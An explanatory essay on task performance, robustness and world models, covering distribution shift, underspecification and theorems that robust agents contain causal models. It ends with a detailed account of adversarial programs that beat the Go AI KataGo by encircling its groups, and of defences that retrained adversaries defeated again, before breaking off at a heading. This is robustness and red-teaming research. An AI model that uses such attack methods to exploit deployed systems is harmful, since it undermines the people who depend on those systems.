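# Task performance and robustness to the unforeseen: when does deeper understanding matter?

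## What separates doing a task well from understanding it?

People and machines can become very good at a task through practice and then fail when its circumstances change. A system is robust to the extent that its performance survives such changes. Many of the engineers, psychologists and AI researchers who study robustness think that someone who understands how a task works will cope better with an unforeseen change than someone who only knows how to perform it. Whether that is true, and for which changes, is largely a question for experiment.

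Two drivers make the same trip to work every morning. One, the route driver, has memorized the trip as a list of turns, while the other, the map driver, knows the city's streets. On an ordinary morning they take the same roads in the same time, and a passenger could not tell which was which. When the city closes a road halfway along, the map driver works out another way, but the route driver doesn't know the streets well enough to fix the list.

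While the road stays open, the trip is a fixed task, meaning that its rules, inputs and scoring stay the same between practice and test. Other fixed tasks include chess and Go under tournament rules, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems.

### How machines learn, and what a score measures

Most current AI systems contain a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs on a body of examples are right or nearly right. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict missing or following words, and can therefore write text of its own. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards,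 so it doesn't need right answers to copy. In self-play, a game program practises by playing against copies of itself. In search, a program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best prospects, which requires no learning. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with search.

To find out what a network has learned, its builders usually keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. These examples come from the same source as the training examples. This matters because, as Dietterich (2017) points out in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the theory of machine learning gives guarantees only when training and test cases follow the same distribution, meaning that each kind of situation turns up equally often in both. A distribution shift is a change between training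 and use in how often, or in what combinations, situations occur.

Dietterich's group at Oregon State University ran into this problem when it trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on new photographs of those insects, but real samples from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other species of bugs and worms. Because all 54 possible answers were insects, the system had to label every twig as an insect. The group tried letting it abstain when its confidence was low. With the confidence threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 percent of the insects it should have recognised and accepted more than 20 percent of the objects it should have rejected.

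The good test score did not reveal the problem because it measured average performance, which gives rare situations little weight. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs, and s(x) the score in that situation. Average-case performance is the sum of p(x) × s(x) over all situations, and worst-case performance is the lowest s(x). Suppose the city closes the road on two mornings in a thousand. The route driver then arrives on 99.8 percent of mornings, and the worst case is a complete failure. If roadworks now close the road every other morning, the average drops to 50 percent because p has changed, although the driver drives exactly as before.

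Which of the two measures matters depends on the stakes and on whether anyone is looking for weak spots. An opponent in a game can steer play toward the worst case, and researchers sometimes train an adversary to do this. Such an adversary learns only to beat one particular opponent and need not be good at the game in general. But Dietterich notes that a planner who assumes the most damaging values for everything uncertain often ends up with a very poor plan, and that researchers therefore limit how much damage the imagined opponent may do. He also describes the compromise of maximising the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. In his example, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but sacrificed a good part of the best outcomes.

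### Known and unknown conditions

All of this presupposes that somebody can write down the situations. Engineers of automated cars have had to think about the ones nobody has written down, and their safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into a grid. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise what the standard asks for:

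| | Harmless | Leads to hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers confirm that the risk is acceptable | Engineers assess the risk explicitly and modify the function to reduce it |
| **Unknown** | No specific action, since nobody has identified the scenario | Engineers use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough |

The aim is to "minimize the set of unknown and hazardous scenarios" (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). The number of scenarios in a cell is a poor guide to its danger, because risk also depends on how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it does. The standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles on the road after release, in case earlier analysis missed a hazard.

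The word "unexpected" covers several situations that call for different preparation. A bridge on the way to work that opens for ships four times a year is a foreseen but rare problem. Either driver can learn a detour for it, if four mornings a year are worth the trouble. Summer roadworks are a known kind of change, but of unknown size. Drivers expect them but can't predict which streets will close or for how long. A memorised detour may run through a closed street, so a map or an earlier start is better preparation.

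An unknown unknown is a condition that the people who built or tested a system did not think of, and so could not list or prepare for. Any example is therefore no longer unknown to the person who gives it. Dietterich uses the standard example in AI, a potato in a car's tail pipe, to explain why no list of the conditions for starting a car is ever complete. The car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but the tail pipe must also be free of potatoes. He adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because a more complex model needs more data to learn from.

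It also matters whether a condition is unknown only to the system or also to the people testing it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines an unknown unknown relative to the system, as a case on which a model is highly confident and wrong. In the paper's example, an image classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works in training because of a coincidental pattern and fails when the pattern no longer holds. But people already know about white dogs, and a tester who thought briefly about the training pictures would come up with them, just as Dietterich's group thought of the twigs before putting its system to use.

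A situation can be new to a program even though its designers planned for it. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a learning program that encounters situations outside its awareness. The program gives each new situation a neutral starting value and learns from there. For worlds with finitely many situations and actions, the paper proves that the program loses about as much reward as existing methods that never face such situations. But the designers expected new situations to appear and specified how the program should handle them. They knew what kind of change to expect, though not how large it would be. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can cope with something its designers never considered.

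### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

In ordinary speech, we would say that the map driver understands the streets and the route driver doesn't. Philosophers have given several accounts of understanding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) introduces as a "protean concept". In the sense relevant to changed conditions, understanding something means having a model of how it works that correctly predicts what would happen if it were changed.

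The definition draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, summarises it as the view that causal information explains because one can use it to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The "if" refers to an intervention, by which Hitchcock and Woodward mean an idealised manipulation of the supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, the route driver might notice that traffic is light whenever the café on the corner is shut. The driver can use this pattern to forecast traffic, because both happen on public holidays, but it gives the wrong answer to "what if the café closed for good?" A causal model represents which things cause which, and therefore what would follow from an intervention.

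Some philosophers focus on the model itself and hold that understanding a thing means grasping the network of dependences it belongs to. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, since a model can be more or less accurate and cover more or less of the network. This fits the map driver, whose map helps with closed roads but not with fuel shortages. The account also separates understanding from how quickly someone learns new skills, which the AI researcher François Chollet considers central to intelligence.

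Understanding of this kind can be expected to help when conditions change. Dietterich observes that causal models carry over to new settings better than models of correlation do, because they predict correctly in a novel situation as long as the causal variables are the same. That is a substantial condition, and an unknown unknown may well violate it.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in effect tested the two drivers. They trained neural networks to predict the next turn of a taxi ride through Manhattan, given the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned only from shortest routes, another from random wanderings. Both chose a legal next turn almost every time, and on trips not in its training data, the shortest-route network produced the shortest possible route 97 percent of the time. The researchers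 then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones. When they replaced 1 percent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 percent; when they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The network trained on random wanderings still gave valid routes 97 percent of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

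Vafa and colleagues concluded that even this sturdier network was far from having recovered the map of Manhattan. When they drew the street map that its routes implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree. They examined the same network's internals and found a faithful map, which they count as a world model, an internal representation of the parts of an environment and how actions change them. On unusual journeys the network loses its place on the map, and when they strengthened its internal signal for the current position, much of its performance returned. So a good world model is not sufficient for right answers, which the definition above also requires.

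### Is reliable behaviour all there is?

Not everyone accepts that understanding is more than performance. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of language researchers on whether a model that learns only from text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51 percent said yes and 49 percent said no. Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts and causal mental models, which people use to predict, generalise and reason about what could have happened instead. They found these abilities largely missing from AI systems, but they were writing about the generation of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, not the models of late 2026.

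They also take the rival view seriously, asking whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations spurious if a huge system of them produced abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding". *Understanding Understanding* (2024) likewise builds its framework from questions, answers and explanations, which can vary from case to case. This approach has much in its favour, since teachers judge their pupils' understanding by what the pupils say and do, which is all they have to go on.

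The difficulty is deciding which behaviour to look at. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options hinted at the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did about as well as guessing. Game-playing programs pick up similar shortcuts. Vafa and colleagues construct an extreme case, a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

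A defender of the rival view can reply that such behaviour was never reliable, and that a wider test showed this. This is correct and removes most of the disagreement, because answering a what-if question is also behaviour. The definition used here does not require a machine to feel anything or to work as a brain does. Under it, even a route driver who had memorised a detour for every possible closure, if anyone could, would count as understanding the route. On a route of twenty streets, that means 20 detours for single closures, 190 for pairs, and over a million for all combinations, while one map covers them all. A large neural network can store far more than a driver can, so how far it gets by memory alone has to be tested case by case.

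The definition keeps the matter from being settled by choice of words. If "understanding" meant performing well under every change, it would protect against surprises by definition, and no experiment could count against the claim. If it meant an inner grasp of a specifically human kind, no experiment could show that a machine had it. But we can check the answer to a what-if question by making the change and watching what happens. We can then find out separately whether the people and machines that answer such questions well also cope better with the unforeseen. In a particular case, they may not. When a fuel shortage empties the pumps, the map driver may be stranded despite knowing the streets perfectly, while the route driver may get to work all week because he always fills the tank on Sundays.

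## When must a good performer have a model of how its world works?

A fixed task never strictly requires understanding. Any rule that gives the right outputs for the inputs that occur gets a perfect score, whether it is a causal model, a memorised list or a pattern that happens to hold. A tester who sees only the score can't tell which of these produced it.

### Equal scores, different rules

The builders of a network also cannot rely on training to find the rule they want. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on test examples kept out of training. If the builders look only at performance on those examples, the predictor they get depends on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start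 of training.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks almost everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and another with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, so their early curves coincide. But the ten-day disease peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the two-day disease with less than 5 percent. If people halved their contacts, the ten-day disease would still grow, at 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 a day, while the two-day disease would die out, at 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15.

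Both forecasts come from the right causal equations, so a model of the right form can still give wrong answers to what-if questions when the data don't determine its parameter values. Epidemiologists get around this by using outside evidence, such as data on how long patients carry the virus.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in the neural networks of the time. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs, changing only the random starting numbers. On the standard test, the copies scored 75.9 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the altered pictures. A larger classifier with far more training data scored 86.2 percent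 on the standard test, but its copies' scores also varied more on altered pictures. Similarly, the scores of ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training than on the standard test.

The average could have fallen just because pixelated pictures are hard. The spread between copies is better evidence of underspecification, because the copies had the same design and training data. These networks are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are little evidence about current systems. But the argument applies to a network of any size, as long as several rules pass its test.

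D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which using the shortcut does lead to a higher test score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, so a network that ignored them would probably have scored lower on the test. But there are no marks when the network is supposed to help make the initial diagnosis.

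### How many changed cases justify a lower score?

Suppose a shortcut is right in 98 percent of normal cases and 50 percent of changed ones, while a causal rule is right in 95 percent of both. Let c be the share of changed cases. The two rules then have the following accuracy:

- Shortcut: 0.98(1 − c) + 0.50c = 0.98 − 0.48c
- Causal rule: 0.95

The causal rule makes fewer mistakes when 0.98 − 0.48c is less than 0.95, or when c exceeds 0.03/0.48 = 6.25 percent. Below that share, someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should use the shortcut.

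Mistakes in changed cases may be more serious, however. If each one costs ten times as much as a mistake in a normal case, the average costs are:

- Shortcut: 0.02(1 − c) + 10 × 0.50c
- Causal rule: 0.05(1 − c) + 10 × 0.05c

These are equal when 0.03(1 − c) = 4.5c, so c = 0.03/4.53, or about 0.7 percent. The causal rule is therefore the better choice if at least one case in 150 is changed.

In general, the break-even share is a/(a + kb), where a is the shortcut's lead in normal cases, b is the causal rule's lead in changed cases, and k is how many times worse a mistake is in a changed case. If the two rules score equally in normal cases, a is zero and so is the break-even share, but the test score then doesn't help identify the causal rule.

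The most important assumption is that the change leaves the causal rule unaffected. If the causal rule's accuracy in changed cases drops to 70 percent, b shrinks from 0.45 to 0.20 and, with equal costs, the break-even share rises to 13 percent. If it drops to 50 percent, the causal rule is never the better choice. The assumption is reasonable when a change affects a cause but not the link between the cause and its effect. For example, rain still slows traffic if it starts to rain more often, but not if the city roofs over the road. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) studied how fast models relearn after a change, using pairs of one cause and one effect. It found that when the change is to the cause, the causal model adapts faster by a large factor.

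The example also assumes that a higher normal score requires giving up some robustness, which isn't true of every task. And it treats c as known. Nobody knows c for an unforeseen change, but the calculation still gives a threshold for it. It is easier to judge whether changed cases could plausibly make up more than 0.7 percent of the total than to estimate their exact share.

### Doing well under many changes

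The break-even calculation compares two rules under one change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, asked whether an agent that does well under a great many changes must have a causal model. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a doctor, a firm or a program.

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's world as a set of variables with causal links between them. Each variable takes its values with probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its decision doesn't affect the variables, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather. They leave out trivial tasks, in which one way of deciding is best however the world changes.

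A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent's regret, δ, is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus the expected payoff of its own.

The changes in the theorem are local shifts and mixtures of them. A local shift changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it at one value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes for no. A mixture applies one shift with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies but can't practise under it.

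Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's best policies under all these shifts determine the whole causal model. The exceptions are tasks in which the numbers happen to cancel exactly. Someone who knew the policies and the payoffs could work out, for every variable that bears on the payoff, which variables influence it and with what probabilities. If an imperfect agent's regret never exceeds some small δ, its policies determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss the weakest causal links.

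The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a driver must choose between the main road and a side road before seeing the traffic. If the main road is jammed, the side road saves 10 minutes; if not, the main road saves 5. On the way the driver passes the café that shuts on public holidays, when traffic is light. Now the city closes the café for good. If p is the probability of a jam after the closure, the side road saves 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 minutes on average. When p is below one third, this is negative and the main road is better.

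An observer can find p from the driver's choices by setting up a lottery. With probability q, the city only closes the café. With probability 1 − q, it closes the café and also fills the main road with lorries. The driver knows q but not the outcome. The side road now saves q(15p − 5) + 10(1 − q) minutes on average, which is zero when q = 2/(3(1 − p)). If jams occur on 20 percent of mornings whether the café is open or closed, the best choice switches from the side road to the main road as q rises past 0.83. An observer who sees the driver switch there can calculate that p is 0.2. If the observer repeats the test with the city keeping the café open and gets the same p, the café has no effect on the traffic.

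A driver who thought the café caused jams might expect them on only 5 percent of mornings after the closure, as on public holidays, and would switch at q = 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.83 this driver takes the main road although the side road is better, and at q = 0.75 the mistake adds an average of one minute per trip. An error in the causal model thus leads to regret under a suitably chosen shift. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the payoff and work backwards through their causes until they have the whole network.

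Their own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so deciding well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases relate to symptoms.

Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every good controller must have a model of the system, although people had long cited it for that claim. The 2024 theorem avoids this problem by requiring good decisions under many different conditions.

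### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The 2024 theorem covers only agents that don't affect their surroundings, which excludes most robots and game players. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to agents that do. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues instead varied the agent's goals and kept its environment the same.

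The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The world model is the list of these probabilities. A goal is a series of sub-goals in a set order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best achievable chance is 80 percent, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

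An observer can then estimate the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes at a sticking door that opens 70 percent of the time. Its goal is either to press a red button and then get the door open at most k times in ten tries, or to press a blue button and then get it open more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it has chosen. When k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 percent, so a perfect robot presses blue. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it presses red. The observer uses the switch at 7 to estimate the door's probability of opening as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 tries, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so with ten tries it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which makes the estimate rougher.

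For a transition with true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, because an estimate of a true probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But even an agent that is only a tenth as successful as it could be must have an accurate model if it maintains that level of success on goals that are 10,001 sub-goals deep.

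The bound is much less informative about rare events. With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points for a transition that happens 1 percent of the time. The error can be larger than the probability itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happened. This matters for robustness because a change in conditions can make a rare event common.

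Agents that look only one step ahead don't need a model of how their world works. To reach a desired state in the very next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely. It will choose the same action whether that action has a 60 percent chance of success and the alternative 30, or 90 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect one-step agent don't constrain the transition probabilities. In their proof, every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

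The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment, so it doesn't cover a program with a single goal either, however far ahead the program looks. A chess program, for example, only has to win at chess. It may have learned a good model of the game, but its results don't prove that it has.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.17 for the least experienced agents to 0.07 for the most experienced. With deeper goals, it fell to 0.03. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method worked because average performance was good. The experiment shows that an observer can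 recover a model from choices alone. It doesn't show that agents without a built-in model develop one, because these agents were built to plan with an explicit model.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems show that an agent that performs well must have a model, but not that an agent with a good model will perform well. Richens and Everitt prove that someone who has an accurate causal model, and knows which shift has occurred, has enough information to work out a policy with low regret. But an agent may have this information and fail to use it. The Manhattan taxi network in the previous section seems to have done so, if Beckmann and colleagues are right that it contained a faithful map but lost track of its position on it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

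"Contain" also has a weak meaning here, since an agent contains a model if someone could calculate the model from its choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal or shift would qualify, so the theorems do not show whether a trained network holds its model in a form that researchers could find inside the network.

The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt note that this makes the agent's task easier, so the agent needs at least as much knowledge when changes come unannounced. But that knowledge may not be enough in such cases. For example, a driver who has a perfect model of the café and the traffic but hasn't heard about the lorries will take the main road and get stuck.

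The theorem's most serious limit for unforeseen conditions is that it covers only shifts in variables already in the description. Within that limit it is very general, since mixtures of shifts can produce any distribution over those variables. But Richens and Everitt exclude changes that add a variable and changes in how cases are selected. If the description covers only roads, traffic and the café, low regret under all its shifts does not show how well the performer would handle a fuel shortage.

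The theorem would cover fuel shortages and much else if the description included everything that might matter, whether or not the agent can observe it. But it would then apply only to agents that do well under shifts in all of those variables, including the ones no tester has thought of, and nobody could check whether a real agent met that condition.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't cover changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. An agent may be able to predict tomorrow's traffic and café hours from today's without knowing whether either affects the other. These predictions are enough for planning, but not for working out what happens to traffic when the city closes the café.

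Later work has weakened the assumptions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average, even if they sometimes choose at random. Some of his theorems also cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that never affects its success on the tasks being tested. Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. A doctor may know how often patients recover with and without a drug, and still not know whether a particular patient who took it would have recovered without it.

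Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents could meet the 2025 theorem's conditions for very deep goals. They prove that for any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and for any failure rate below 100 percent, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. They therefore propose to certify an agent's model one transition at a time. An online shopping agent, for example, may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and can be badly wrong about parts of the site it never needs. But their procedure takes the true probability of each transition as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so a tester can use it only for parts of the world the tester already understands.

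## How can a superhuman Go program lose to a trick that amateurs see through?

The theorems above don't cover a program that only has to win at one game, so we can't tell from its wins how well it understands the game. Researchers have investigated this in Go by attacking KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019 and that learned by self-play. KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary games, but it has lost thousands of games to an opponent that a novice can beat.

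### Liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The player whose stones occupy or surround more points at the end wins.

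Under most rules, a player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is therefore permanently safe, or alive. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but can't legally fill the first. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead. Players tend to leave dead stones on the board, because capturing them takes moves. If two groups without eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured.

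### How the attack unfolds

The attack on KataGo builds three layers of stones. A small group of the attacker's stones sits in the middle, KataGo's stones form a ring around it, and more of the attacker's stones close in around the ring. If the ring has no eyes and runs out of liberties, the attacker captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical game in which KataGo played Black against an attacking program. White's first moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent. At move 20 White began to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, a group that any experienced player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let Black have the centre. From move 74, White used the dead group as the core of a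 trap. The black stones around the group joined up into a ring, which White surrounded over more than a hundred moves.

Black could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. The researchers' Go expert thought someone with only a few months' experience might have found the necessary moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring was lost. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

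### An opponent trained for one victim

Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network picks out promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and each step of the search is called a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo version they attacked, the strongest available in mid-2022, was already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

They trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, except that its opponent was a copy of KataGo that did not learn. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not read the numbers inside it. The adversary started out playing at random, and a random player never beats KataGo, so they first trained it against an old, weak version. As it improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

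Their first adversary exploited the scoring. KataGo had trained under rules for computer play that treat every stone left on the board as alive. The adversary left stones scattered around KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found the ring.

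The new adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although it used only 600 itself. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be below 60 or above 80 percent. Wang and colleagues put the computation used to train the adversary at 14 percent of that used to train KataGo. In later work, a higher estimate for KataGo's training lowers the figure to 10 percent.

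The adversary plays Go at a novice's level. After more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it was ranked about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, a novice himself, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Rating systems place all players on a single scale of strength, which works well only if such circles are rare.

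Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than it would do against perfect play. Suppose two perfect players share the colours equally. Each then wins half the games. For a player π, the exploitability is

(highest win rate that any opponent can achieve against π) − 50 percent.

Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent's win rate in Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, but the win rate of any trained adversary sets a lower limit on it. A 97 percent win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits means that its exploitability at that setting is at least 47 points out of a possible 50, which its record against professionals would never have shown.

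Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary against two other strong programs without retraining it. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The team calculated that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, learned the trick from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based bot then available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, free moves at the start which would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. So the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

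### Three defences

Once people knew about the ring, KataGo's builders could prepare for it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The first was Wu's own. From December 2022, he started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024.

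They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so a group the adversary would have lost survives. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won fewer when KataGo searched more.

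For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round of defence, 18 percent of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries when it used a moderate amount of search. But it had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the undefended KataGo of 2022. It also lost to the adversary from the last round and to two others that had never played the intermediate versions.

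In the table, the cost is the adversary's total training computation as a share of its target's.

| Target | Adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
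| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New, first variant | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New, second variant | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The adversaries' training differed too, so the rising figures for KataGo's successive networks don't show that it was getting worse. The defences did help. None of the new adversaries reached the original's 97 percent at 4,096 visits, and two were almost harmless once their target searched that much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

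Every adversary in the table wins by capturing a ring. The rings differ in size and position, and in the shape of the small group inside. Tseng and colleagues think that a human who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The usual defence is to capture the small inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo learned to deal with the rings in its training but still misjudged slightly different ones.

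The third defence was to use a vision transformer, a network whose layers can combine information from distant points of the board directly. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer. By their estimate it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

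Training this adversary took more than four times as much computation in total as training its target, so the result isn't evidence that attacking transformers takes little computation. But most of that computation had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and retraining the adversary took less than training the transformer.

### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

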